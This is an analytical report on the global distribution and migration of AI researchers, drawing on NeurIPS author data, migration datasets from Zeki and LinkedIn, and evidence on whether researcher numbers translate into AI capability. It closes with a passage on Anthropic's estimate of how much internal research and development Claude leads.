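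By 2025 China had overtaken the United States. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,046 author entries for China and 9,058 for the United States. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, which draws on data from The Economist, puts about 37% of the world's top AI researchers in China, compared with the 28% that MacroPolo found in 2022.

The table converts the Paper Copilot and MacroPolo figures into the number of authors in the United States for each author in China.

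| Conference | Source | Who counts | US authors per author in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Paper Copilot | All author entries | 9.8 |
| 2019 | Paper Copilot | All author entries | 4.1 |
| 2019 | MacroPolo | Sample of 675 authors | 5.4 |
| 2022 | MacroPolo | Sample of authors | 1.5 |
| 2025 | Paper Copilot | All author entries | 0.75 |

The difference between the two figures for 2019 is too small to matter. If the true Chinese share was 14% instead of 11%, which is within the wider margin of error, MacroPolo's ratio would also be close to 4. Its use of headquarters may also have led it to count some researchers in Beijing as working in the United States.

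Paper Copilot's count puts China 33% ahead in 2025. The count includes every author, so longer author lists on Chinese papers could explain part of that lead.

*The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025) used the conference's complete list of papers and found the same order. China had become the largest contributor and was growing faster than any other region. Since two separate counts agree, it is very likely that China had passed the United States at this conference by 2025.

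When it happened is less clear. MacroPolo's ratio of 1.5 for 2022 puts it after that year. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2022 Venue Overview* shows China already ahead, by 153 entries to 141, but those figures can't be used to date the change. The eight leading countries have only 423 entries in total, although the conference accepted 2,671 papers. The page also includes 153 rejected papers, which could produce about 423 entries on their own, so the country figures may not cover the accepted papers at all.

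American entries tripled between 2016 and 2019, and tripled again between 2019 and 2025. Chinese entries grew sevenfold in the first period and more than sixteenfold in the second, which was twice as long. The United Kingdom's entries more than doubled after 2019, from 436 to 1,044, but it slipped from third place to fourth. South Korea, which had not been among the top eight in 2019, took third with 1,120.

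The United States and China had a combined share of 70% in both of MacroPolo's surveys, so the top-2 share shows no dispersal of top AI research between 2019 and 2022. The Herfindahl index does show some, because the two countries' shares became more even. Their combined contribution to the index fell from 0.59² + 0.11² = 0.36 in 2019 to 0.42² + 0.28² = 0.25 in 2022.

### Active researchers in all publications

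Digital Science, which runs the publication database Dimensions, counts researchers across the whole scientific literature. In a 2025 report, its chief executive, Daniel Hook, put China's active AI researchers at 30,000. Ellis (2025) says in the company's announcement, *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, that this pool "dwarfs its rivals". Future Campus' *China Has AI Lift Off* gives 20,000 for the European Union and 10,000 for the United States.

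This population differs from the NeurIPS authors because it includes people who publish in any journal or conference in the database. NeurIPS would have rejected many of their papers, and many of them would never have submitted there. Hook found that 156 Chinese institutions each published more than 50 AI papers in 2024. Few of these institutions would appear on a list of leading NeurIPS institutions.

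Digital Science doesn't define "active" in its announcement, but the American figure suggests the test is strict. Element AI found slightly more authors than that in the United States in 2018, from just 21 conferences, and the field has grown a lot since. Zeki's broader count of American authors and inventors is 22 times as high. If Digital Science requires, for example, several AI papers over a few years, the test would exclude people who publish occasionally, many of whom may work at American companies. The 30,000 is therefore better evidence for the ratio between countries than for the number of researchers in any of them, and even the ratio depends on the unstated rule.

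According to The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent*, China now has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined. City AM attributes the comparison to Digital Science. Hook's rounded figures don't quite support it, since they give China 30,000 researchers, the same as the European Union and the United States combined, even without Britain. The claim may rest on newer or more exact numbers.

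City AM reports that nearly half of the Chinese researchers are still students, compared with around 30% in the West. If those proportions apply to Digital Science's figures, China has about 15,000 active researchers who have finished their studies and the United States about 7,000, a lead of roughly two to one instead of three to one. The students matter more for the future, if they stay in research.

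The United States appears to do better on more selective measures. China has three times as many active researchers as the United States in Digital Science's data and 1.3 times as many author entries at NeurIPS, but the United States was well ahead among MacroPolo's top 2% in 2022. China gained quickly at NeurIPS after 2022, so the United States may no longer have the same lead.

Country rankings also depend on the subject. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) ranked countries by their papers on large language models and found the United States first and China second in every year from 2019 to 2024. In all AI publications, by contrast, China has long been widening its lead. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) puts its share at 23.7% in 2021 and 35.9% in 2025, while the combined share of the other large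 producers fell from 54.3% to 45.6%. It found that publications had become more concentrated since 2013, mainly because of China's growth. That growth had the opposite effect at NeurIPS, where it made authorship more even because China was catching up with a dominant leader instead of extending its own lead.

### How much can one conference show?

MacroPolo acknowledged in its pilot that NeurIPS is "just one conference" and leans towards deep learning. The United States had 46% of authors at the 21 conferences Element AI counted in 2018, compared with 59% in MacroPolo's count at NeurIPS a year later, while China had 11% in both. NeurIPS probably overstated the US share at that time. In 2020 Element AI switched from conferences to arXiv, a public repository where researchers post papers before publication, because conferences have a limited number of places and counting their authors misses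 some of the field's growth.

MacroPolo's description of researchers with accepted NeurIPS papers as the "top 20%" of AI researchers is also a guess. It is based on the acceptance rate, which is the share of papers accepted, not of researchers. Someone with four submissions, each with a 25.6% chance, would have a 69% chance of getting at least one accepted if the decisions were independent. The rate also leaves out researchers who never submit to NeurIPS.

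The conference became less selective between MacroPolo's two surveys, accepting 21.6% of submissions in 2019 and, by Paper Copilot's figures, 25.7% of 10,411 in 2022. Looser selection could have lowered the American share if the extra papers were mostly Chinese, but it can explain at most 8 points of the 17-point fall. At the 2019 rate, the conference would have accepted about 2,249 papers in 2022, which is 422 fewer. Even if none of those 422 was American, which is very unlikely, removing them would raise the American share only to 50%, or 1,122 of 2,249.

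The comparison is less reliable over a longer period. NeurIPS accepted 568 papers in 2016 and 5,275 in 2025. Although the acceptance rate was similar, having a paper accepted there is now a less rare distinction, and the two sets of authors may not represent the same tier of the field.

A more serious objection is that companies building the most advanced models may publish less of their work. Affiliations at NeurIPS are consistent with this. In 2019, four of the eight most frequent were companies: Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and Meta. In 2025, Google was the only company in the top eight, ranking third behind Tsinghua University and Peking University. Google and DeepMind, which Google owns, had a combined 461 author entries in 2019, and Google had 550 in 2025. If the 2025 figure includes DeepMind, the total rose by 19% while the number of papers more than tripled.

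Author lists can't show whether Google was holding back papers or the universities were growing faster. But if American companies keep more of their research private than Chinese ones do, the counts understate the number of researchers in the United States. The United States would have needed about 3,000 more author entries to match China's total in 2025, more than five times the number Google had that year. American companies together could be keeping that much research private, so it is less certain which country had more researchers in 2025 than which had more authors. Such secrecy could hardly explain China's rise from a tenth of the American total in 2016.

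Counts based on conference papers also omit people who never publish. Element AI acknowledged in its report that it might miss work by private laboratories, think tanks and independent researchers, according to TechHQ's *There's a global AI talent shortage, and a lack of diversity*. Engineers are a much larger omission. Rathinam and Kinoshita's estimate of 519,000 AI developers in the United States is about 50 times Element AI's count of American authors, though the two figures are eight years apart. The data also omit China's engineers, so the ratio of authors in the two countries can't be used to infer the ratio of engineers.

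Some authors work in two places. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), in *From Beijing to San Francisco*, found a growing number of double affiliations in the 2025 papers, often a university post combined with a job at a major AI laboratory. Most such pairs are probably within one country and don't affect national totals. When the two affiliations are in different countries, counting both adds the same researcher to each country's total, while counting only the first makes the result depend on the order in which the author listed them.

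## Following AI researchers across borders

A conference paper lists where its authors work, but not where they came from. To study migration, analysts have to look up each author's education and career history, or use online profiles that record when someone changes country.

These studies agree that leading AI researchers increasingly come from China and increasingly work there. Chinese researchers who were already in the United States in 2019 have mostly stayed. It is much less clear whether fewer people now move to the United States. Two datasets in the 2026 AI Index show opposite trends, and the report's headline figure, an 89% fall since 2017, probably doesn't measure arrivals.

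### How to detect a move

MacroPolo looked up where the NeurIPS authors in its samples had taken their first degree, gone to graduate school and found work. It counted them as working abroad if the first degree and the current job were in different countries. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up some of the 2019 authors again six years later. According to Stanford HAI, LinkedIn counts a migration when a member changes the location on their profile, for example from Paris to London. Zeki uses the locations listed in people's online career histories.

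Comparing a researcher's first degree with their current job shows that they moved, but not when. A professor who left Beijing in 1995 counts the same as a student who left last year. The comparison also leaves out any study or jobs in between. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes the career of Kaiming He. He studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took a doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, where he co-wrote the most cited research paper of this century. He now works at MIT and Google DeepMind. Comparing only his first degree and current jobs would show a single move from China to the United States.

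The country of a researcher's first degree is also only a "rough proxy" for origin, as Sheehan and Zhuang put it. The computer vision researcher Fei-Fei Li grew up in Sichuan but took her first degree at Princeton, so this method counts her as an American who never moved. It would count an Indian who went to California for a first degree at 18 and then returned home as an American who emigrated. These errors probably matter most for countries with many foreign undergraduates, such as the United Kingdom. Few foreigners take a first degree in China, so a Chinese degree is good evidence of Chinese origin, but the method misses Chinese people who left before university.

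MacroPolo calls the people working abroad "foreign nationals", but it recorded their degrees, not their citizenship. Many who moved long ago have presumably become citizens of the country where they work.

### Where NeurIPS authors come from, and how many stay

MacroPolo found that the share of top-tier researchers with a first degree from China rose from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022. Over the same period, the share of all top-tier researchers working outside their home country fell from 55% to 42%.

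China explains much of that fall, but not all of it. In 2019, 37% of the Chinese graduates worked at Chinese institutions, according to Sheehan and Zhuang, so 63% worked elsewhere. The Economist puts the share who had remained in China in 2022 at 58%, which leaves 42% abroad. Subtracting the Chinese graduates from the totals gives the share of everyone else who worked abroad:

2019: (55% − 29% × 63%) / 71% = 52%

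2022: (42% − 47% × 42%) / 53% = 42%

So researchers from other countries became less mobile too. If 52% of them had still worked abroad in 2022, the overall share would have fallen only to 47%.

Nearly all Indian graduates in MacroPolo's 2019 sample worked abroad, but one-fifth of those in the 2022 sample had stayed in India. The share who stayed probably did rise, but the one-fifth figure is imprecise. About 44 people in the 2019 sample had an Indian degree and an American employer. If the 2022 sample had about 50 Indian graduates, one-fifth would be ten people, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

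The Economist applied the same method to a random sample of 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025, with almost 4,000 authors. It found that 51% started out in China and 12% in the United States, down from 20% in 2019. Nine of the ten universities that produced the most authors were Chinese. Tsinghua accounted for 4% of authors, compared with 1% for MIT, the leading American university.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, covers a larger sample of 10,280 authors from the same conference. 凤凰网 reports that nearly 60% of them had a first degree from a Chinese university. The gap between this and The Economist's 51% is too wide to be sampling error. It may come from authors whose degrees the researchers couldn't find. If those authors made up 13% of The Economist's sample, leaving them out would raise its figure to 59%.

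The two studies give similar figures for the share of Chinese graduates who work in China. The Carnegie study found 57% in 2022 and 69% in 2025, and The Economist found 58% and 68%. For 2019, The Economist gives "roughly a third", a little below the 37% from Sheehan and Zhuang. An early study reported in MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* found that only about a quarter of Chinese authors worked in China, which makes the change look even larger.

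The share working in China can rise because more people stay for graduate school or because more return after studying abroad. The Economist has figures on both. By 2025 about three-fifths of Chinese graduates had continued their studies in China. Of those with a graduate degree from abroad, 28% had returned, up from 12% in 2019. Suppose that 95% of people who go to graduate school in China also work there. Then:

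2025: 60% × 95% + 40% × 28% = 68%

This matches the reported share. On the same assumption, the 37% for 2019 implies that only about 30% had stayed for graduate school:

2019: 30% × 95% + 70% × 12% = 37%

If the return rate had stayed at 12%, the 2025 share would still have reached about 62%. Most of the increase seems to come from people who never left rather than from returning scientists. For example, none of the core contributors to the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model had a foreign degree.

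One bias probably makes retention look higher than it is. A Chinese graduate who joins an American laboratory and stops publishing drops out of the count, while one at a Chinese university may need NeurIPS papers to win promotion. Suppose one Chinese graduate abroad has stopped publishing for every two who still publish. Of every 100 who publish, 68 are in China and 32 are abroad, so the count would miss another 16 abroad, and the true share in China would be 68 / 116 = 59%. If researchers abroad hardly ever stopped publishing before 2022, this correction would remove nearly all of the rise since 2022, but it couldn't remove the rise since 2019.

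China has had much less success attracting foreigners. In 2025 there were 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States for every one who had moved the other way, according to *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026).

### The 100 who were already in the United States

Figures like these come from a new group of authors each time, so they can't show what happened to any particular person. Sheehan and Zhuang went back to the 675 authors in the 2019 sample. Exactly 100 of them had a first degree from a Chinese institution and worked or studied at an American one in 2019. By late 2025, 87 of those 100 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere.

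Forty-one of the 87 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were still doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. The ten who went to China included two start-up founders, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Losing 10% of a group can therefore have a disproportionately large effect.

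With 100 people, the margin of error on the 87% is about 7 points. That makes it hard to distinguish from the roughly 90% of Chinese doctoral graduates who stayed in the United States in earlier decades. Sheehan had expected more to leave, and called the result "honestly quite surprising" in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. (The Economist also cites the 87%, but it is Sheehan's figure, not a second finding.)

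If people left at a steady pace, 87% remaining after six years means that about 2.3% left each year. This is compatible with a steep fall in arrivals, because the study includes only people who had already arrived by 2019. The two enter the net flow separately:

Net flow = arrivals − (leaving rate × people already there)

Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers work in the United States and 2.3% leave each year. If 100 arrive in a year, the net flow is 100 − 23 = 77. If only 30 arrive, it is 30 − 23 = 7. The net flow is 91% lower in the second case, but anyone who followed the original 1,000 would find 87% still there after six years in both cases.

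The authors who would show a fall in arrivals are the younger ones, many of whom were not yet publishing in 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang infer from the rising share of Chinese graduates who stay in China that the United States is attracting fewer of them. The share going to the United States has certainly dropped. In 2019, 56% of Chinese graduates in the sample were at American institutions. The shares for later years follow from the make-up of the American group. Chinese graduates were 38% of authors at American institutions in 2022, as KrASIA reports, and 35% in 2025 in The Economist's sample, level with American graduates. Multiplying by the American share of all authors, and dividing by the Chinese graduates' share, gives:

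2022: 38% × 42% / 47% = 34%

2025: 35% × 32% / 51% = 22%

But as with American authors in general, a smaller share of a growing conference can still mean more people. The last row converts the shares into accepted papers:

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese graduates, as a share of all authors | 29% | 47% | 51% |
| Share of them at American institutions | 56% | 34% | 22% |
| Share of American-based authors with a Chinese degree | 27% | 38% | 35% |
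| Their equivalent in accepted papers | 227 | 426 | 591 |

By this measure, the number of Chinese graduates publishing from American institutions more than doubled in six years. Some of them arrived long ago, so the table can't show how many came in any one year. Data on researchers' moves are needed to show a fall in arrivals.

### Did arrivals in the United States fall by 89%?

Stanford HAI wrote in the chapter highlights of the 2026 AI Index that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had dropped 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. *Inside the AI Index* (2026), its summary for general readers, repeats the 89% figure.

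The body of the chapter reports net flow to the United States from Zeki's data, not how many people moved there. Net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. The chart gives the unit only as a 12-month rolling average, but the 2025 values for all countries are multiples of one-twelfth, so they are probably people per month. In that case the United States gained about 3,895 authors and inventors a year at the peak and 312 in 2025.

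If the headline percentages also describe net flow, they imply values for two other years:

| Year | American net flow per month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 236 | 26.0 / (1 − 0.89) |
| 2022 | 324.6 | published |
| 2024 | about 130 | 26.0 / (1 − 0.80) |
| 2025 | 26.0 | published |

These values fit the range of the chart, so the headline was probably calculated from net flow and then worded as if it described arrivals. Net flow can fall even when arrivals don't. If 1,000 people arrived in both years while departures rose from 110 to 902, net flow would fall from 890 to 98, or by 89%. The published data don't show how much of the actual fall came from fewer arrivals and how much from more departures.

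On these figures, net flow rose by more than a third between 2017 and 2022, then fell by 92% in three years, so starting the comparison in 2017 also makes the decline look longer than it was.

### What Zeki's data leave out

Zeki's coverage makes the fall even harder to interpret. According to Stanford HAI, Zeki has identified 658,000 authors and inventors outside China, and the published data cover 21 countries. Those countries' net flows in 2025 add up to 0.33 people a month, or four a year. The total would almost certainly be further from zero if Zeki counted people arriving from Iran, Russia or China, so it seems to count only moves between the 21 countries, which cancel out in the total.

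The fall in American net flow may have more to do with Indian researchers than with Chinese ones, who probably account for little of it. On Stanford HAI's chart, the scale for India extends down to −350, while ±40 is enough for every other country except the United States. India's net loss probably peaked at around 300 people a month, close to the size of the American peak. By 2025 it was 16.9 a month. If the two peaks coincided, the American fall is largely a fall in net migration from India.

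Reporting lag could account for some of it too. People often take months to update their profiles after a move, especially after a layoff or a career break. Until they do, Zeki carries forward their last known residence, so a researcher who has moved from Bangalore to Seattle still counts as living in India. A 12-month average makes the line smoother but can't restore moves that nobody has recorded yet. The effect on the latest year is roughly:

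Measured net flow = true net flow × share of moves already recorded

If the true American net flow in 2025 was still 130 people a month, and Zeki had recorded only a fifth of that year's moves, it would have measured 26 a month. A fifth seems low, since most people have good reason to list a new job, so delays in listing new jobs probably explain part of the last year's drop but not all of it. Outside the United States and India, no country had a net gain or loss of much more than seven people a month in 2025. Missing records would produce such small net flows, but so would a general slowdown in migration.

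Lag is a weaker explanation for the earlier part of the fall, because people had had at least a year to update their profiles. If the headline's 80% refers to net flow, that flow was already about 60% below its peak by 2024.

### Why LinkedIn shows a rising inflow

LinkedIn's figures in the same report show the opposite trend. American net inflow was 1.2 per 10,000 members in 2025, up from the 0.40 that the 2024 AI Index gave for 2023.

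Stanford HAI gives more than one figure for the United States in 2025, however: 1.22 in a bar chart ranking countries, 0.92 in a chart of trends on the next page, and 1.07, exactly halfway between them, in the methodology appendix. The two charts differ more for Luxembourg (5.23 in the ranking and 7.76 in the trends), the United Arab Emirates (4.40 and 6.52) and Canada (1.23 and 0.07). Stanford HAI doesn't explain the differences. The charts may cover different periods, but a simple rescaling can't be the reason, because the American figure is lower in the trends while Luxembourg's is higher.

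The change in LinkedIn's definition of AI talent between the two editions may explain most of the apparent growth since 2023. When more members count as AI talent, more of the people who cross a border count as AI migrants. Dividing by density allows for this:

Net inflow per AI worker = net flow per 10,000 members / AI workers per 10,000 members

The United States had about 35 AI workers per 10,000 members in 2023 and 88 in 2025.

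2023: 0.40 / 35 = 1.1%

2025: 1.22 / 88 = 1.4%, or 0.92 / 88 = 1.0%

By this measure, the inflow was roughly the same in both years, so LinkedIn's data are poor evidence that it rose, though they show no sign of a collapse.

Zeki's figures can be compared with LinkedIn's using the same calculation. Zeki recorded a net gain of 312 people in 2025, or 0.14% of the 220,520 American authors and inventors in its data.

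| | Zeki | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | People with visible AI research, data or models | Members with two AI engineering skills or any past AI job |
| Where they can move from | Apparently only the other 20 countries | Any country |
| Evidence of a move | Places in a career history | Change of profile location |
| American net flow in 2025, as published | 26.0 people a month | 1.22 or 0.92 per 10,000 members |
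| As a share of American AI talent | 0.14% | 1.0% to 1.4% |

At Zeki's peak in 2022, the annual gain came to nearly 2% of its 2025 total, so the two sources were once much closer.

Part of the gap in 2025 may reflect a real difference between the groups, since companies could be bringing in many engineers and data scientists while fewer established researchers move. Canada, Germany, Australia and Singapore all had a net loss in Zeki's data for 2025 but a net gain in both of LinkedIn's charts. Those countries may be losing researchers to the United States or elsewhere while attracting a wider group of AI workers from countries that Zeki doesn't cover.

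Timing probably accounts for some of the gap too. LinkedIn counts a move when the member changes their location, so if someone moved in 2023 but updated their profile in 2025, the move seems to count towards 2025. Late updates about earlier moves can therefore make up for recent moves that people haven't yet recorded. Zeki appears to date a move from the person's career history, so a late update is added to the year of the move, and the latest year is incomplete until its late updates arrive.

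Both sources miss an important route from China into the United States. LinkedIn records no move for a student who leaves China without a profile and creates one in Boston, and Zeki's data exclude people in China. Neither source can be used to test Sheehan and Zhuang's concern that fewer Chinese researchers are arriving.

Zeki's data show a slowdown since 2022 that is probably real for the people they cover, but its size is uncertain. If late updates caused much of the 2025 drop, next year's AI Index should show a higher figure for 2025. Separate totals for arrivals and departures would show whether fewer researchers are coming or more are leaving.

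## Does having the people produce the capability?

Governments track the migration of AI researchers because they expect a country with more of them to build better AI. The number of researchers matters, but it predicts national output poorly. China has more AI researchers than the United States by several recent counts, but in 2025 the United States released 50 notable AI models and China released 30. The European Union has about twice as many active AI researchers as the United States by Digital Science's count, but all of Europe released two notable models that year.

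### Why researchers do better near one another

Where researchers live within a country can affect how much they produce. The economist Alfred Marshall explained why in 1890, writing about English industrial towns, and his reasons also apply to AI. In a large cluster, a laboratory can quickly find someone who can train a model across thousands of chips, and that specialist can risk a narrow career because other employers nearby want the same skill. People also learn from one another when they change jobs or meet socially, including about failed experiments, which researchers rarely publish. And a cluster has enough customers to support specialised suppliers, such as investors who can judge an AI start-up.

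The size of the effect is hard to measure because big clusters, meaning large groups of inventors in one field in one city, may attract people who would produce more patents anywhere. To address this, Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, followed 109,846 inventors over time and compared the same person's output in smaller and larger clusters. The ten largest clusters held 69% of American inventors in computer science and 77% in semiconductors.

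Moretti found that inventors who moved to a large cluster produced more patents, and better ones. The 2019 working-paper version of the study, which uses patents from 1971 to 2007, gives an elasticity of about 0.066:

Patents per inventor ∝ (cluster size)^0.066

An inventor in a cluster twice as large produces about 5% more patents a year (2^0.066 = 1.047), and one in a cluster ten times as large produces about 16% more.

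The working paper also looks at Rochester, New York, where the collapse of Kodak after 1996 roughly halved the local high-tech cluster. Inventors there who had never worked for Kodak or in photography became about 21% less productive relative to inventors elsewhere. That is much larger than the drop of about 4% that the elasticity implies for a halved cluster. Kodak's decline probably hurt Rochester in other ways, so I trust the smaller figure more.

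Moretti's working paper estimates that the United States would produce about 11% fewer patents if every city had the same number of inventors in each field. The estimate is based on prolific patent holders in the years before deep learning, and the effect could be larger or smaller for AI. AI researchers share papers and code freely, which makes distance matter less, but much of the know-how for training very large models stays inside a few companies. Even if the effect were twice as large for AI, clustering couldn't explain why the United States released 50 notable models and Europe released two.

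### Models and papers by country

Stanford HAI takes its model counts from Epoch AI, a research group that lists models it considers notable because they advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or attracted many citations. A country gets credit for a model if at least one author works at an institution there. Epoch AI selects the models by hand, and a small specialised model counts the same as a flagship.

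The table sets those models beside several measures of research, some of them from earlier sections.

| Measure | United States | China | US figure for each 1 in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 1.7 |
| 100 most-cited AI papers, 2024 | 46 | 41 | 1.1 |
| NeurIPS author entries, 2025 | 9,058 | 12,046 | 0.75 |
| Share of AI citations, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% | 0.6 |
| Share of AI publications, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% | 0.4 |
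| Active researchers (Digital Science) | 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.3 |

The United States does better on the more selective measures, and best on the one that costs most to produce.

China was credited on 33 of the most-cited papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024, while the American count fell from 64 to 46. Nearly all of China's gain came in the last year, when its count rose from 34 to 41. But more countries shared credit for each paper that year. The ten countries in Stanford HAI's chart had 119 credits between them in 2023 and 155 in 2024, so China's share of those credits fell from 29% to 26%. From 2021 to 2024, China's share rose from 23% to 26% and the American share fell from 44% to 30%. The American decline is therefore clearer than the Chinese rise. Much of the share that the United States lost and China did not gain went to places such as Hong Kong and Australia. Recent papers are still gaining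 citations, so the 2024 list may change.

Models and papers also come from different organisations. Companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models in 2025, and universities alone produced one. But companies contributed six of the 100 most-cited papers in 2024, down from 19 in 2022. A count of authors therefore mostly measures university research, which may be only loosely related to what a country's companies can build. One company can also account for most of a small country's total, as LG's AI laboratory did in 2025 with four of South Korea's five notable models.

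### Chips, capital and data

A researcher can write an influential paper with a modest number of chips, but training a leading model takes a great many. According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and is now equivalent to 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. American models also seem to be trained with more computing power than Chinese ones, though the leading American developers no longer publish the figures. All this takes capital, and Fattorini and colleagues ranked the United States first in private AI investment in 2023, with China second.

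Access to data probably differs less between countries, because developers everywhere can collect text from the public web. How they use it varies more. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the American non-profit Ai2, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) than xAI's Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several benchmarks. Stanford HAI attributes this to careful pruning and selection of its training data, so skilled people can evidently make up for some missing chips.

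How far they can do so matters a great deal for what headcount is worth. Suppose country A has 10,000 researchers and 5 units of computing power, while country B has 30,000 researchers and 1 unit. If people and chips can partly replace each other, a simple formula might be:

Output = √(researchers × computing power)

A then produces 29% more than B, and B could raise its output by 41% by doubling its number of researchers. Suppose instead that every 1,000 researchers need 0.2 units of computing power to do any useful work. B can then equip only 5,000 of its researchers, A produces twice as much as B, and training more people in B would not raise its output.

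Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, describe something closer to the second case. In their model, a shortage of skilled workers, AI chips, electricity, water or data can stop a country's AI capability from growing, however much it has of the others. A country can recruit workers abroad or train more, though training is slow and expensive. They propose to measure national power in AI by computing capacity and the number of frontier models, and don't count workers. But the model is qualitative, and they haven't estimated which shortage limits any actual country.

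### What DeepSeek's researchers show

DeepSeek is a useful test because it built strong models with fewer chips than its American rivals. According to its technical report, the company trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export rules. That suggests good engineers can make up for a fair amount of missing computing power. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, so there was presumably a limit to how much its engineers could make up for.

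In *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of the people behind DeepSeek's models. They found 356 authors on DeepSeek's seven main papers, up from 223 on the first five. They could establish affiliations for 271, and 145 of those (53.5%) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Depending on the other 85, the share among all 356 could be anywhere from 41% to 65%. It is probably above 53.5%, since people without a traceable record are likely to be young and to have moved around less.

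Those 145 people are evidence for the view that China no longer needs American universities. A few hundred researchers, most of them trained in China, were enough to build a leading model, and China has tens of thousands to choose from. Keeping Chinese students out of the United States, or persuading more of them to stay, would not have affected researchers who never went there.

The 80 authors with some American affiliation average 4,108 citations each and are the most accomplished group in the study, which could be used to argue that American training still matters. The median for all authors is 681, but that isn't comparable with an average, because a single author with 100,000 citations would add 1,250 to the average of a group of 80. People who have worked abroad also tend to be older, so they have had longer to collect citations.

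The better evidence for this side may be the 31 people who appear on all seven papers. Only ten of them are known to have spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions, or 32%, compared with 53.5% of the wider group. Foreign experience therefore seems more common at the centre of the company than around it, although some of the other 21 may have no known affiliation. (The earlier finding that none of R1's core contributors had a foreign degree can still be right, since an affiliation may be a short visit or a job.)

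The Hoover Institution study treats researchers who leave after training in the United States and researchers who train in China and never come as separate problems for American policy. It found that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. That is not a general rate of return, because the study starts from people who worked on papers by DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and so leaves out Chinese researchers who stayed in California and never worked with it. Sheehan and Zhuang started from researchers already in the United States and found that 87% had stayed.

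The small size of DeepSeek's research group may matter more to the link between headcount and capability than where its members trained. Its 356 authors equal about 1% of China's active researchers by Digital Science's count. Many countries have that many capable people, but few have brought them together in one organisation with enough chips and money.

### How a ranking turns talent into a score

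National rankings avoid the question of how people and chips combine by simply adding them up. The Global AI Vibrancy Tool, the Stanford ranking introduced earlier, first puts each of its 42 indicators on a scale from 0 to 100:

Score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Fattorini and colleagues sort the indicators into eight groups, called pillars, and take a weighted average within each. The overall score is a weighted average of the pillars:

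Overall score = sum of (pillar weight × pillar score) / sum of pillar weights

For 2023 this gave the United States 70.06, China 40.17 and the United Kingdom 27.21.

Five of the ten indicators in the economy pillar describe talent or demand for it: LinkedIn's hiring rate, skill penetration, density and net migration, and Lightcast's share of AI vacancies. All five are rates, so they favour small countries even in the version of the ranking that doesn't adjust for population. If the lowest talent density in the 2023 sample was 0.1%, Israel scored 100 with a density of 1.13%, and the United States scored 24 with 0.35%.

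China's talent scores are probably not based on Chinese data. LinkedIn's and Lightcast's series both leave out mainland China, and the tool replaces a missing value with the median of the other countries. Unless the tool had another source, China received that median on all five indicators.

This has little effect on the overall ranking because talent has little weight in it. If all pillars and indicators had equal weights, the five talent indicators would make up 1/8 × 5/10 = 6% of the total. Even a change from 0 to 100 on all five would move a country by only about 6 points, and the United States led China by 30. If a user set the economy pillar to 10 and the other seven to 1, the talent indicators would make up 29%, and China's missing data would matter a good deal.

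Four senior members of the AI Index team chose the default weights. Each gave every pillar and indicator a weight from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the medians. They thought education and responsible AI were important but gave them lower weights because the data covered too few countries, so the weights partly reflect how much data was available.

Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two countries only if each leads on at least one pillar. Suppose one country scores 80 on research and 40 on the economy, and another scores 50 and 80. With weights of 10 for research and 5 for the economy, the first wins by 67 to 60. With the weights swapped, the second wins by 70 to 53. A country that led on every pillar would rank first under any weights. The United States comes close to that, so its first place is fairly secure, while places further down depend more on the weights.

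The ranking can't be used to test whether talent produces capability, because its total includes both the workers a country has and the models they built.

### When AI does part of the research

All these comparisons assume that people do the research. That is becoming less true at the companies building the most advanced models. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

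IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology site's article, explains how Anthropic built the index. The company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated each task on a scale devised by Epoch AI. AI "leads" when it does most of a task from a general instruction and a person only supervises. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it entirely on its own. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

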